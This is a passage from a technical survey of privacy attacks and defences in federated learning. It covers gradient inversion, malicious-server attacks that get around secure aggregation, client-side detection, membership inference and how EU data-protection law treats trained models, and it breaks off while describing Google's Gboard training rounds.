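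Sharing only part of a model does not guarantee that local data stay private either. Du and colleagues argued that clients who fine-tune a large model often send only a small add-on, which severely limits what an attacker receives. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked such add-ons in image models. Its clients held 16 private images and took two to eight training steps, and one generator-based attack improved as the number of steps grew. In Du and colleagues' own tests on one network, the gradient of a block with 2.27% of the parameters gave a better copy of the data than the full gradient did.

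The sceptics' best argument is still that these attacks struggle with large batches. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think that researchers underestimate the danger, but even they write in *ARES* that passive attacks usually work only on batches smaller than 64. Their own stronger attack requires the server to alter the model's parameters.

### Cheap defences

Encryption takes extra computing time and noise lowers accuracy, so many researchers have looked for a change to the update that defeats the attack but barely harms training. The record (3, 0.2, 7) is enough to compare the simplest of these changes. Without a defence, the client sends weight gradients of (1.5, 0.1, 3.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5.

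| Change to the update | Weight gradients sent | Bias gradient sent | What division returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to half the length | 0.75, 0.05, 1.75 | 0.25 | 3, 0.2, 7 |
| Secret learning rate (× 0.7) | 1.05, 0.07, 2.45 | 0.35 | 3, 0.2, 7 |
| Pruning the smallest number | 1.5, 0, 3.5 | 0.5 | 3, 0, 7 |
| Rounding to four levels | 1.17, 0, 3.5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Adding noise of about size 1 | 2.3, −0.8, 3.1 | −0.4 | −5.75, 2, −7.75 |

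Clipping and a secret learning rate change only the scale of the update, which the division cancels. Attacks that compare directions also ignore the scale. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that clipping had almost no effect on the attacks even when it badly damaged accuracy. Pruning, which sets small gradients to zero, removes one value and leaves the rest exact.

Rounding the numbers in an update works better. In a test with 100 clients, Du and colleagues found that storing each number in two bits stopped the strongest attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. They judged most of the lightweight defences effective, but by a generous standard that accepted accuracy losses of up to 30%.

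The harder test is an attacker who knows which defence the client uses. The server in federated learning normally does, since it coordinates the training. Against pruning, for example, it can ignore the zeros and match only the numbers that remain. Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, tried practical adjustments of this kind on images of handwritten digits, using each defence's recommended settings. The attacks got past all five of the defences they tested:

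- ordinary pruning of small gradients
- Soteria, which prunes selected gradients so as to distort the network's internal picture of the record
- Dual Gradient Pruning, which removes the largest and the smallest gradients
- PRECODE, which adds a randomised layer to the client's model
- CENSOR, which sends a gradient perpendicular to the true one

Luo and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that trains a separate model to undo pruning, noise and even the compression of each number to its sign. The attack needs data similar to the client's, which a server may not have.

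Sending a perpendicular gradient can also hinder training, because moving a model at right angles to its gradient doesn't, to a first approximation, reduce the error. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, found that one published defence of this type contained a mistake that made the gradients it sent point partly towards the true one. With the mistake corrected, training could fail.

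### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues concluded that a defence should irreversibly change every number in the gradient. Their method treats a layer's gradient as a table, breaks it into patterns and sends only the strongest. Clients whose data are mostly of one class drop more patterns, because they are easier to attack. The method outperformed the older defences in tests on images, movement data and speech. But dropping the weaker patterns changes nothing when a client trains on one record, because every row of the table is then a multiple of that record and the table has only one pattern.

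Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient and keeping a fixed angle between the true and altered gradients. The model still moves in a useful direction, and the noise shrinks along with the gradient. They prove that this resists inversion under certain assumptions, but their general test of safety is weak. It measures how far the true record is from any record that would produce the altered gradient, so doubling every gradient counts as protection, even though a server that knows about the doubling can simply halve the numbers. Noise that shrinks with the gradient also does not provide differential privacy, because its size depends on the private data.

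Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, change what clients share. Each client keeps its final classifying layers and a private list of numbers. A second network turns that list into the parameters of the rest of the model, and the client sends only this second network to the server. They say this breaks the direct connection between the shared parameters and the data. This does withhold pieces that the standard attack needs, including the layer that reveals labels. But the second network still learns from the private records, so its updates depend on them, and hiding the other pieces does not limit how much those updates can reveal.

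*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) presents a defense that disguises the units of text the client trains on. Its designers tested five ways an informed attacker might guess the original words. On one set of sentences, none scored above 0.21 for word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. This is better evidence than a test against an uninformed attacker, but it covers only the guessing methods the designers thought of.

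*Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) presents a training method that rescales each update according to the client's earlier steps, which might hinder a simple attack. The paper notes that an attacker who knows the method and can estimate those steps could reverse the scaling, and it claims no formal guarantee.

### Which defences give a guarantee

Differential privacy is the only way of altering an update described here that limits what an attacker can learn no matter how much they know about the defence. The clipping limit fixes the size of its noise in advance, and the server cannot subtract the noise because each draw is random and secret. For this reason, the usual adjustment of averaging over the random choices a client might have made does not work, and Luo and colleagues left noise out of their test of informed attackers.

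The noise has to be large enough to protect the records. *SPEAR++* recovered 75% of batches of 20 images by its looser standard when the noise was about as large as a typical number in the gradient. That noise was thousands of times smaller than the clipping limit, so the privacy guarantee would have been meaningless. Stronger noise reduces accuracy, and Ren and Zhang calculate that, for a simple class of models, the upper limit on the extra error grows with the square of the noise. Noise protects a client from the server only in the local version, or when secure aggregation or secure hardware hides the exact update.

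Secure aggregation alone ensures that the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates. Dividing one summed gradient by another then gives a mix of every client's records, but if only three banks take part, one bank's unusual payment could still dominate the mix.

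## Recovering records by sending devices an altered model

The operators of a malicious server decide which model the clients compute on, so they can choose parameters that make the records in a batch easy to separate. An honest-but-curious server has to work with whatever mixture of records ordinary training produces.

### Sorting a batch with thresholds

Fowl and colleagues published the basic method in 2022. It uses a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, which switches a neuron off when its score plus bias is negative. The server gives every neuron in the layer the same weights, so they all compute the same score for a record. It gives each neuron a different bias, which works as a threshold, so a neuron is on only for records that score above its threshold.

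Take the two network connections from the gradient example, (3, 0.2, 7) and (1, 0.6, 3), and set every weight to 1. The connections then score 10.2 and 4.6. A neuron with a threshold of 4 is on for both, while a neuron with a threshold of 8 is on only for the first. If both connections have an error signal of 0.5, the server receives the first two rows below and calculates the third:

| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Ratio |
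|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 4 (both connections) | 2, 0.4, 5 | 1 | 2, 0.4, 5 |
| Threshold 8 (first connection only) | 1.5, 0.1, 3.5 | 0.5 | 3, 0.2, 7 |
| Difference | 0.5, 0.3, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.6, 3 |

Subtraction removes the connection the two neurons share, and division then recovers the other one exactly. With 1,000 neurons, the server can split a batch into 999 slices at once.

The attack works only if each record's error signal is the same at both neurons, or differs by a factor the server knows. The server therefore also sets the later layers, for example by making all their weights and biases positive so that no later ReLU switches off.

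The thresholds also have to fall between the records. To place them well, Fowl and colleagues needed to know roughly how clients' data were distributed. CTP, a 2025 attack, removed that requirement by searching over several rounds. The server checks which slices contain records and places the next round's thresholds inside those. The attack recovered up to 1,024 photographs from one batch in ten rounds.

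### Telling a record from a mixture

CTP could detect an empty slice but could not distinguish a slice with one record from a slice with several. It kept dividing each slice until it was narrower than a width the attacker had chosen in advance. If two records had scores closer together than that width, the attack returned a mixture of them as if it were a record.

An attacker can often spot a mixture of photographs by looking at it, but a mixture of connection records can look as real as the originals. Mixing the two connections above gives (2, 0.4, 5), which means two failed logins, a delay of 0.4 seconds and 5 kilobytes of data. Fractions would expose some mixtures in columns of whole numbers, but not in columns such as amounts or durations.

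Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *No More Guessing*. They note that even an attack that recovers only 10% of a batch is a serious threat, but much less so if the attacker can't tell which 10% is right. Earlier ways of checking reconstructions did not suit tables. One attack from 2023 repeated each reconstruction 10 to 30 times and trusted the quarter of the columns that varied least. SPEAR can verify its copies, but only if the batch has fewer records than a record has values, which means fewer than 18 records for a table with 18 columns.

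Their own attack, VGIA, compares two rounds:

1. The server notes the total gradient of a slice.
2. It then changes the final layer's weights at random, which changes each record's error signal by a different factor.
3. In the next round, it puts at least one new threshold inside the slice, which divides it into pieces.
4. It checks whether scaling the new pieces and adding them up can reproduce the old total.

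Suppose the old total is (2, 0.4, 5) and the new error signals are 0.4 and 0.1. If the new threshold separates the two connections, the pieces are (1.2, 0.08, 2.8) and (0.1, 0.06, 0.3). Multiplying them by 1.25 and 5 and adding the results gives the old total, which shows that the separation succeeded. If the threshold doesn't separate them, there is one piece, (1.3, 0.14, 3.1). Multiplying it by 1.54 gets the first number right but makes the second 0.22 instead of 0.4, so the server has to keep dividing.

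Diana and colleagues prove that this test is correct with probability 1 if no record in the slice is a weighted sum of the others. Once the server has isolated a record, it also recovers its label by finding the value that would produce the gradient it received. This works even when the label is a number, such as a person's income.

### Results on tables

In the main experiment, one client held 2,048 census records from California and trained a model to predict income. The model had three fully connected layers, the first with 1,000 neurons. VGIA recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12. CTP needed 20 rounds, even with the ideal width, which a real attacker would not know. After four rounds, CTP had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones. VGIA was slower at first but returned no false records.

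On a table of house sales with 18 columns, VGIA recovered every record in 10 rounds. CTP, with its width set too large, missed more than half of the records and returned about 420 false ones. VGIA also recovered a full set of small photographs in 12 rounds. On motion-sensor data with 561 columns, rounding errors kept both attacks from recovering every record. None of these datasets contains intrusion or payment records, but those have the same form, with columns of counts, amounts and durations.

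The main results assume that the client takes a single training step on all its records at once. The attack also has to reach the same client in about a dozen rounds while that client's records stay unchanged. Phones in a large system may take part only once, and a home router keeps collecting new traffic, so a bank that joins every round with a fixed table of past payments is a much better target.

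Local training weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. Diana and colleagues also tested a client that trained on 1,024 records in smaller batches. After 30 rounds, the attack had returned these average numbers of records:

| Passes over the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 560 correct, 18 false | 804 correct, 182 false |
| Five | 259 correct, 27 false | 547 correct, 138 false |

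The model changes while the client trains, so records drift across the thresholds and the certificate is no longer guaranteed to be correct. In these four settings, between 3% and 20% of the returned records were false. The client used a very small learning rate, and a larger one would probably cause more drift.

### Models that start with other layers

This attack suits tabular data because models for such data often start with a fully connected layer. Image models usually don't, so Fowl and colleagues inserted one in front. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that inserting a layer is easy to block, because standard software for loading a model either reports an error or ignores layers the client doesn't expect.

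Boenisch and colleagues (2023) kept the model's architecture but altered its parameters so that the early layers were meant to pass the picture through unchanged. The attack loses negative values because ReLU sets them to zero, and training software usually rescales pictures so that about half their values are negative.

ARES, the March 2026 attack by Gong and colleagues, also leaves the architecture unchanged. It uses thresholds in a fully connected layer deep in the model to recover that layer's inputs for each picture. It then works backwards to the simplest picture that fits those inputs, relying on the regularity that makes photographs compressible. With 256 detailed photographs in a batch, its copies scored 41.6 decibels, compared with 14.9 for Fowl and colleagues' method without the inserted layer. Gong and colleagues also recovered text and audio. They did not test tables, which often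 lack the regularity of photographs, but the attack would not need to work backwards if a model for tables started with a fully connected layer.

### When the server receives only a sum

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the server still chooses the model from which each client computes its update. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that this control lets the server defeat the protection, even if the cryptography is perfect.

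In the earlier example, phones A, B and C held the values 4, 7 and 1. The server sends A the ordinary model and sends B and C a dead model, whose weights and biases are all zero or below. The dead model's ReLU units never activate, so its gradient is zero whatever data B and C hold. The masks cancel as usual, and the total is 4 + 0 + 0, which is A's value. The attack works the same way with a million phones. The server can then invert A's update to recover records, and it could also send A a model with thresholds in it.

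B and C could notice that their gradients are zero and drop out, leaving the server with too few phones to remove the masks. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a less visible version. The server trains two of the model's parameters to react only to one particular record, and sends the other phones a model in which only those two parameters always have zero gradient. If the summed gradient for the two parameters is not zero, the target almost certainly trained on that record or a very similar one. This membership inference takes a single round, and on small photographs it was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128.

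Another version gives each client its own small part of the model to train and sets the rest to zero, so the clients' updates occupy different positions in the sum. Gong and colleagues combined this with ARES and recovered pictures from ten clients despite secure aggregation, with 320 or 640 pictures in total. The recovered copies scored above 50 decibels.

All these attacks send different models to different clients, so *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends verifying that everyone received the same one. Clients could compare short fingerprints of their models, but the server relays their messages and could replace the fingerprints. Each client would therefore have to sign its fingerprint with a key that the others can verify without trusting the server. This kind of independent identity check would also keep the operators from filling a round with fake phones.

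The server can still send the same altered model to everyone. If ten banks each take one step on that model, the sum of their gradients is the gradient of one batch ten times as large. The server can use the thresholds to sort that batch too, though it may take more rounds. Secure aggregation would then hide which bank a payment came from, but the payment record might identify the customer. Diana and colleagues did not test VGIA against secure aggregation.

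### How much access the attacker needs

These attacks require changing what the server sends, so an honest-but-curious employee with access to the logs can't carry them out. Gong and colleagues note that a hacker who breaks into the server temporarily can. A short break-in would be enough for the attacks that need one round, but VGIA needs continued control over about a dozen rounds. A provider's assurance that it is honest is of little use to a bank that joins because it does not want to trust the operator with its records. The experiments were all simulations on public data, so they show what an operator could do but not how often it happens.

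### Whether clients can notice

Clients could inspect the model before training it. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. The client checks for layers whose neurons are identical or multiples of one another, and for biases that are sorted or evenly spaced. It also runs its own records through the new model and the last one it trained, and looks for sudden jumps in the error or unusually small gradients.

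The checks caught every altered model from four recent attacks in 22 test set-ups. In 19 of these, fewer than 1% of honest rounds set off a false alarm. The highest false-alarm rate was 34%, which would make a client skip about one honest round in three. Less sensitive settings cut that rate to about 4% and still caught nearly all the attacks. The tests covered only image models.

VGIA was not among the four, but its neurons have identical weights and its first thresholds are evenly spaced, so the checks would probably flag it at once. An attacker could try using only a tenth of the neurons and shuffling their order. This would make the layer look more normal, but the attack would need more rounds, and the altered model would probably still make poor predictions on the client's own records.

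SEER, published by Garov and colleagues in 2024, was designed to hide the alterations. The server trains the altered model together with a secret decoder, so the model has no handmade patterns. SEER can extract one image, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512. Wang and Li trace its success to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each record using averages over the whole batch and so lets the model react to whichever image is darkest. Without that step, the attacker needs a fixed cut-off for darkness, and the chance that exactly one image in the batch meets it is only about 37%. Many newer models don't use batch normalisation, and several steps of local training overwrite the alteration. Carletti and colleagues detected SEER even in models with batch normalisation, because the altered model suddenly became much worse at its task.

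Wang and Li conclude that such attacks can't be both effective and hidden and are no serious threat in practice. The evidence on image models mostly supports this conclusion, provided that clients check for the attacks. The conclusion is less convincing for tabular data, where the attacker needs neither an extra layer nor batch normalisation, and VGIA still recovered at least a quarter of the records after five passes of local training. Wang and Li's detector takes less than a second on a powerful desktop computer, but they give detailed results for only one attack.

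The company that runs the server often writes the phone software too, so users would have to trust it to check its own models. A public log would let outsiders check them. The server would publish every model it sends, along with the model's fingerprint, and clients would refuse any model not in the log. This would expose a server that singles out one client, and researchers could run tests that are too slow for a phone. Google's newer keyboard system uses public logging for the programs that process people's data.

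### Noise added on the device

If the client clips its update and adds the noise itself, the differential privacy guarantee holds whatever model it received, because clipping limits the size of the update even when the model has been altered. The noise has to be scaled to the clipping limit, since an amount that hides a record in a normal batch may be far too small if the altered model makes that record dominate the update.

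VGIA looks especially vulnerable to noise, since it subtracts nearly equal totals and already suffers from rounding errors, but Diana and colleagues left testing this to future work. Gong and colleagues tested ARES with noise. At ε = 10 the recovered copies still scored about 20 decibels, meaning a typical pixel was off by a tenth of the brightness range, so many pictures would remain recognisable. Stricter settings made the trained model much less accurate. Wang and Li also cite a finding that differential privacy fails against SEER. These results don't contradict differential privacy's guarantee, which is very loose at ε = 10, but they do mean that noise that keeps a model accurate may be too weak to stop the attack.

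Because ε adds up over the rounds, the client should also keep its own count and stop at a fixed limit, regardless of how many rounds the server reports.

Distributed differential privacy protects better against the dead-model attack than secure aggregation alone. Phones B and C return zero gradients, but they still add their shares of the noise, so the server gets a noisy version of A's value. The protection is weaker if the operators control some of the phones, because those phones can omit their shares.

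## What the finished model reveals, and when the law treats it as personal data

Secure aggregation and secure hardware can hide every update, but the finished model still has to leave the server. A phishing filter goes to every phone that uses it, and a joint fraud detector goes to every bank that helped train it. Recipients usually can't rebuild whole records from such a model, but they may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

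Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. Suppose a bank trains a model to sort suspected frauds into types, such as stolen cards and false loan applications. Every training record belongs to a suspect, so anyone who establishes that Alice's record was among them learns that the bank suspected her. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cancer model trained on patients' records. If a bank instead trained a fraud detector on all its customers' records, membership would reveal only that Alice has an account there.

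### Comparing models trained with and without a record

Training reduces a model's error on the training records, so the model usually fits them better than other records. In the simplest attack, the attacker calculates the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below the average for training records. This fails on easy records. For example, any competent fraud model classifies an ordinary supermarket payment as harmless, whether or not it was trained on that payment.

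A better attack estimates how well the model would fit the record without having trained on it. The attacker needs a copy of the record, its correct label and some data similar to the training data:

1. He trains many models of the same design on the similar data, half of them with the record and half without. Researchers call these shadow models.
2. He runs the record through each shadow model and notes the probability it gives to the correct label.
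3. He does the same with the real model.
4. He checks which group of shadow models the real one resembles.

Suppose Alice's record is an unusual loan application that the bank labelled as fraud. Of the shadow models, 2 of the 100 trained without her record and 80 of the 100 trained with it give the correct label a probability above 90%. The real model gives 93%. A probability above 90% is 40 times as likely if Alice's record was in the training data, whereas differential privacy at ε = 1 would cap that factor at 2.72 (leaving δ aside). For the supermarket payment, nearly all the models in both groups give more than 90%, so the attacker learns almost nothing. People with unusual records are therefore the easiest to expose.

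### What successive rounds add

In ordinary machine learning, the attacker is typically a customer who can only query the finished model. A client in federated learning receives a new version in every round it joins, and the server's operators have all of them. The path from version to version contains information that the last version lacks. Suppose two records are equally hard to classify, but only Alice's is in some client's data:

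| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Alice's bank take part? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probability of the correct label, Alice's record | 55% | 78% | 70% | 88% |
| Probability of the correct label, the other record | 55% | 60% | 64% | 67% |

Someone who has only the last version sees 88% and 67%, and the difference could mean that Alice's record is easier for the model. With all four versions, they would see the figure for her record jump whenever her bank takes part and fall when it doesn't. The server's operators know who took part in each round. Another client may not know this but can still see the jumps.

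*United We Defend* (2026) covers seven attacks of this kind, some carried out by clients and others by the server. One of them, FTA, needs no shadow models and measures how steeply the model's confidence or error on a record changes over the rounds. In every round, another attack, FedMIA, uses the other clients' updates to estimate how a model behaves without the record, then compares the target client's update with that estimate. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that FedMIA relies on, but a client could still follow the shared model from round to round.

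A client can also interfere by training the shared model to get Alice's record wrong and then watching the next versions. If her bank holds the record, the bank's training pulls the model back towards the correct answer. Bai and colleagues list this ability to manipulate the model among the main differences between membership inference in federated learning and in other settings.

### Facts about a group of records

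Property inference reveals something about a client's data as a whole, often something unrelated to the model's task. In an attack presented in 2019, Melis and colleagues detected when a particular person's photos entered the training of a gender classifier. The attack worked because a network trained for one task also learns features useful for others. The attacker collected examples with and without the property, calculated the updates that each kind would cause to the current shared model, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The attacker then subtracted their own contribution from the difference between two successive versions of the shared model and applied the classifier to the result.

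If banks train a model together, one of them could use this method to find out that a rival had started reporting a new kind of loan fraud. That is a business secret, but it may not concern any identifiable customer. The data on a phone usually all belong to one person, so a property of the data is a fact about that person. This attack is much harder for somebody who receives only the finished model, because they have no earlier versions to compare it with.

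### Why average accuracy misleads

In a test with 1,000 people whose records were in the training data (members) and 1,000 whose records were not, an attack that names ten members and no one else would be right about 1,010 of the 2,000. Its accuracy would be 50.5%, barely better than guessing. An attack that names 600 members and 400 non-members would be 60% accurate, but 40% of the people it names would be non-members. The first attack would do more harm to the ten people it exposes, because everyone it names was in the training data.

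Researchers therefore prefer to fix a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members, and report the true-positive rate, the share of members that it finds. Measuring very low rates takes many records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes a 2025 NIST contest in which four clients trained models on soybean genes to predict seed-coat colour. The final test had 73 records, so a single false positive meant a rate of at least 1.4%.

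The contest is still useful because the training was federated and someone else set the rules. The attacker was the server, working with one dishonest client, and had at most 95 candidate records for any one client, too few to train good shadow models. De Carvalho Bertoli instead trained seven simple classifiers to guess membership from the predictions of the clients' models, then trained another to combine their guesses with the models' error, using the dishonest client's known records. His attack came first in the contest against models trained without noise and models trained at ε = 200. It still found some members at ε = 200, where a standard attack based on a single signal failed.

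These conditions favoured the attacker. There were few plants, each with 125,767 gene variants, so the models could easily memorise individual plants. A detector trained on millions of records with a few dozen columns is much less able to memorise individual records. The attacker also queried each client's own model, which secure aggregation would have hidden.

### Several models from the same records

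Organisations often train several models on one dataset. A bank might train a fraud detector, a money-laundering detector and a credit model on the same customers' data. In July 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* that such models leak more together than any one of them does alone. They trained three models on more than 23,000 face photographs, to predict age, gender and ethnicity respectively. Their attacker could query all three models but could not read their parameters. The attacker trained five shadow models per task on similar photographs, then combined the predictions, errors and confidence scores for each candidate photo into one list and trained a classifier on these lists.

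| Result on the face photographs | Best attack on one model | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 73.4% | 86.9% |
| Members found at a 10% false-positive rate | 31.5% | 72.8% |
| Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.1% | 10.5% |

The joint attack found twice as many members at the strict setting, but it still missed about nine in ten despite its 86.9% accuracy.

Even the strict setting overstates the attacker's success if few candidates are members. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 customers are in the training set of the fraud-suspect model, and an attacker who has all 10,000 records does as well as Huang and colleagues did. At a false-positive rate of 1%, he names about 10 real suspects and 99 other customers, so each person he names has roughly a one in ten chance of being a suspect, up from one in a hundred. An unscrupulous lender might turn people down on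 that basis, and most of them would never have been suspects.

Huang and colleagues also worked out when extra models add most. If k models each leak equally on their own, and ρ is the correlation between what any two of them leak, the combined signal is worth

α = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent models. This is a simplified case of their formula. With three models and no correlation, α is 3. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1.5, and at ρ = 0.9 it is only 1.07. Models for very different tasks therefore leak more together than models for similar ones. In tests on celebrity photos, the researchers scored attacks by the chance that a random member ranks above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a model that recognises big noses to a gender model raised the score by 0.158, while adding a model that recognises hats raised it by 0.017.

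The formula also suggests that an attacker gains little from nearly identical monthly releases of the same detector. The attacker gains more if the training data change between releases, since adding or removing a record may cause a visible jump.

Testing models separately can understate what they reveal together, because a model that looks safe alone can still help an attacker. On about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions, an attack on a model predicting the patient's age scored 0.521, close to guessing. An attack on that model and two others together scored 0.886, while the best attack on a single model scored 0.829.

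Two defences weakened the joint attack but lowered accuracy on ethnicity. Training one network for all three face tasks, with most of its parameters shared, cut the attack's score from 0.960 to 0.799 and accuracy from 75.4% to 62.5%. In a separate test with a smaller network, training with differential privacy at ε = 22.7 cut the score from 0.879 to 0.519 and accuracy from 76.6% to 67.0%. The noise protected against this attack better than such a loose guarantee ensures. But the score is an average, so a few people could remain exposed. Also, if each of the three models has its own ε of 22.7, simple addition gives a combined ε of about 68.

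None of these models came from federated training. The result should carry over to finished federated models, because the attack uses only their outputs.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model contains personal data, whoever keeps or uses it needs a legal basis and must respect people's rights over their data. If the model is anonymous, those duties don't apply to the model itself.

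The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that every model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. Authorities have to decide case by case, and a model passes only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

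- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

The assessment covers all the means that the model's owner or another person is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should consider how unusual the training records are, who can get the model, what other information those people may have, how much time and money an attack would take, and what technology is available. A public model therefore needs more resistance to attack than one that only employees can access.

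The Board requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person in the training data, so an average can't establish it. The attack with 50.5% accuracy would be a problem under this test because it exposes ten people with certainty. The Board says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios. It also notes that personal data inferred from a model may be inaccurate, so an attacker's mistakes don't by themselves make a model anonymous.

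The Board gives no number for "insignificant". It lists evidence that an owner can offer, such as differential privacy, steps to limit overfitting and the results of simulated attacks. Passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If an authority can't confirm the claim of anonymity from the owner's documents, it may conclude that the owner has failed in its duty to show compliance.

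### Federated learning and the recipient's point of view

*TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) applies similar reasoning to federated learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote it with the Spanish data protection agency. The two authorities warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, and want both assessed when the system is designed. The processing on each device also falls under the law, even if nothing leaves the device.

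The paper says federated learning is less risky than sharing the raw data and that reconstructing records from updates "in most cases may not be possible". The altered-model attack by Diana and colleagues shows how much this depends on the set-up and the server's honesty. The paper is also not official EDPS policy, so its practical value is in the questions it tells designers to ask.

A court case has since clarified whose ability to identify people matters. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments to the advisory firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to link them to their authors. Several authors complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision.

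In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU overturned that ruling in EDPS v SRB and sent the case back. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances, because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But the collecting organisation's duty to inform people depends on whether it can identify them itself at the time of collection. The SRB could link the comments to their authors, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

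### One update and one finished detector

The judgment concerned comments by individual people, and an update may mix thousands of records, so applying it to federated learning takes some interpretation.

In DÏoT, a home router sends its update to the service provider. If the provider can link the router to a customer's account, it knows whom the update concerns without having to reconstruct any data. If a changed parameter shows that somebody used a particular function of a device, that is information about the customer, at least if she lives alone. The update is therefore probably personal data for the provider. If secure aggregation works as intended, a masked update looks like random numbers to the provider, and the question becomes whether the sum of the updates is personal data.

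A bank's update is harder to classify as personal data. The server's operators know which bank sent it but not who its customers are. They may have no realistic way to single anyone out if the bank trains on large batches and they follow the protocol, but they may recover complete payment records if the batches are small or they send the bank an altered model. Even without a name, a payment record can identify a customer to somebody who knows the payment's exact amount and time, such as the bank at the other end.

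It is debatable whether an attack by the operators counts as a means "reasonably likely to be used". In *Breyer* (2016), the judgment that the Board cites for the word "insignificant", the Court excluded means that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort. The operators could therefore argue that such an attack does not count because it would be illegal. A contract forbidding the attack is weaker protection. The Board also tells authorities to consider unintended uses and disclosure.

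The bank knows whose records it trains on, so it has to tell its customers what it does with their data. After EDPS v SRB, it can't avoid this duty by arguing that the server receives only a list of numbers. It must also name the server's operator as a recipient only if the update is personal data from the bank's point of view, and the judgment does not settle whether the update is.

The Board's test gives very different results for finished detectors in two cases. In FP-Fed's largest simulation, a million participants trained the tracker detector. At ε = 1 for everything a person contributed, no attack on the finished model can find more than about 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Knowing that somebody was among a million browser users also reveals almost nothing about her. The owner of such a model would have a good argument that it is anonymous, though each monthly retraining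 weakens that argument.

It would be much harder to argue that the fraud-suspect model is not personal data if a few banks trained it without noise. Its training records are rare and sensitive. Every member bank receives the parameters and can train shadow models with modest resources. The banks' customer lists, which partly overlap, supply the candidate records that membership inference needs. The banks would have to show that the risk is insignificant for every suspect, and using federated learning would not be enough to show that.

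If the model is not anonymous, a bank that adopts it should also check that the others built it lawfully. If it is anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and that earlier unlawful training should not affect its later use. Payments scored by the detector remain personal data either way.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from January 2026, reproduces the Commission's explanation that the amendment would clarify, in line with the Court's case law, when a person is identifiable. The new text would have made explicit that information is not personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even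 if another organisation can.

This would have helped the operators of federated servers, who could have cited the regulation itself when arguing that a bank's updates are not personal data in their hands. It would also have mattered beyond the GDPR, because the definition affects how the EU's AI Act and Data Act work, according to an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

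The member states' governments, which have to agree the law with the European Parliament, did not accept the change. A leaked compromise draft of 20 February 2026, which the IAPP reported on, had already removed the new definition. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. That position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

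The governments will next negotiate their position with the Parliament, where the subject is just as contested. For its *Ranking* (2026) of the Parliament's members, the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and the EU's online privacy rules. Until the two sides agree on a text and it takes effect, the existing definition applies, and operators have to rely on the Court's reading in EDPS v SRB.

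## The older Google keyboard system: masked updates and added noise

The case for calling a model anonymous is strongest when strict noise hides each contributor in a very large crowd. Google has tried to provide this protection for people who type on Gboard, its phone keyboard, and has published privacy budgets for dozens of Gboard models. These models predict words rather than detect threats, but they learn from what people type. They also trained on real people's phones, while most of the federated detectors described so far ran only in simulations.

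### A training round on 6,500 phones

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe Google's standard recipe. Google trains a separate model for each feature, language and country, such as next-word suggestions for people who type Spanish in Spain. The models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, depending on the size of the dictionary. Each one first learns from public web pages, which saves about 1,000 rounds on phones. A round then works like this:

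1. Phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi report to the server, unless they have contributed to the same model too recently.
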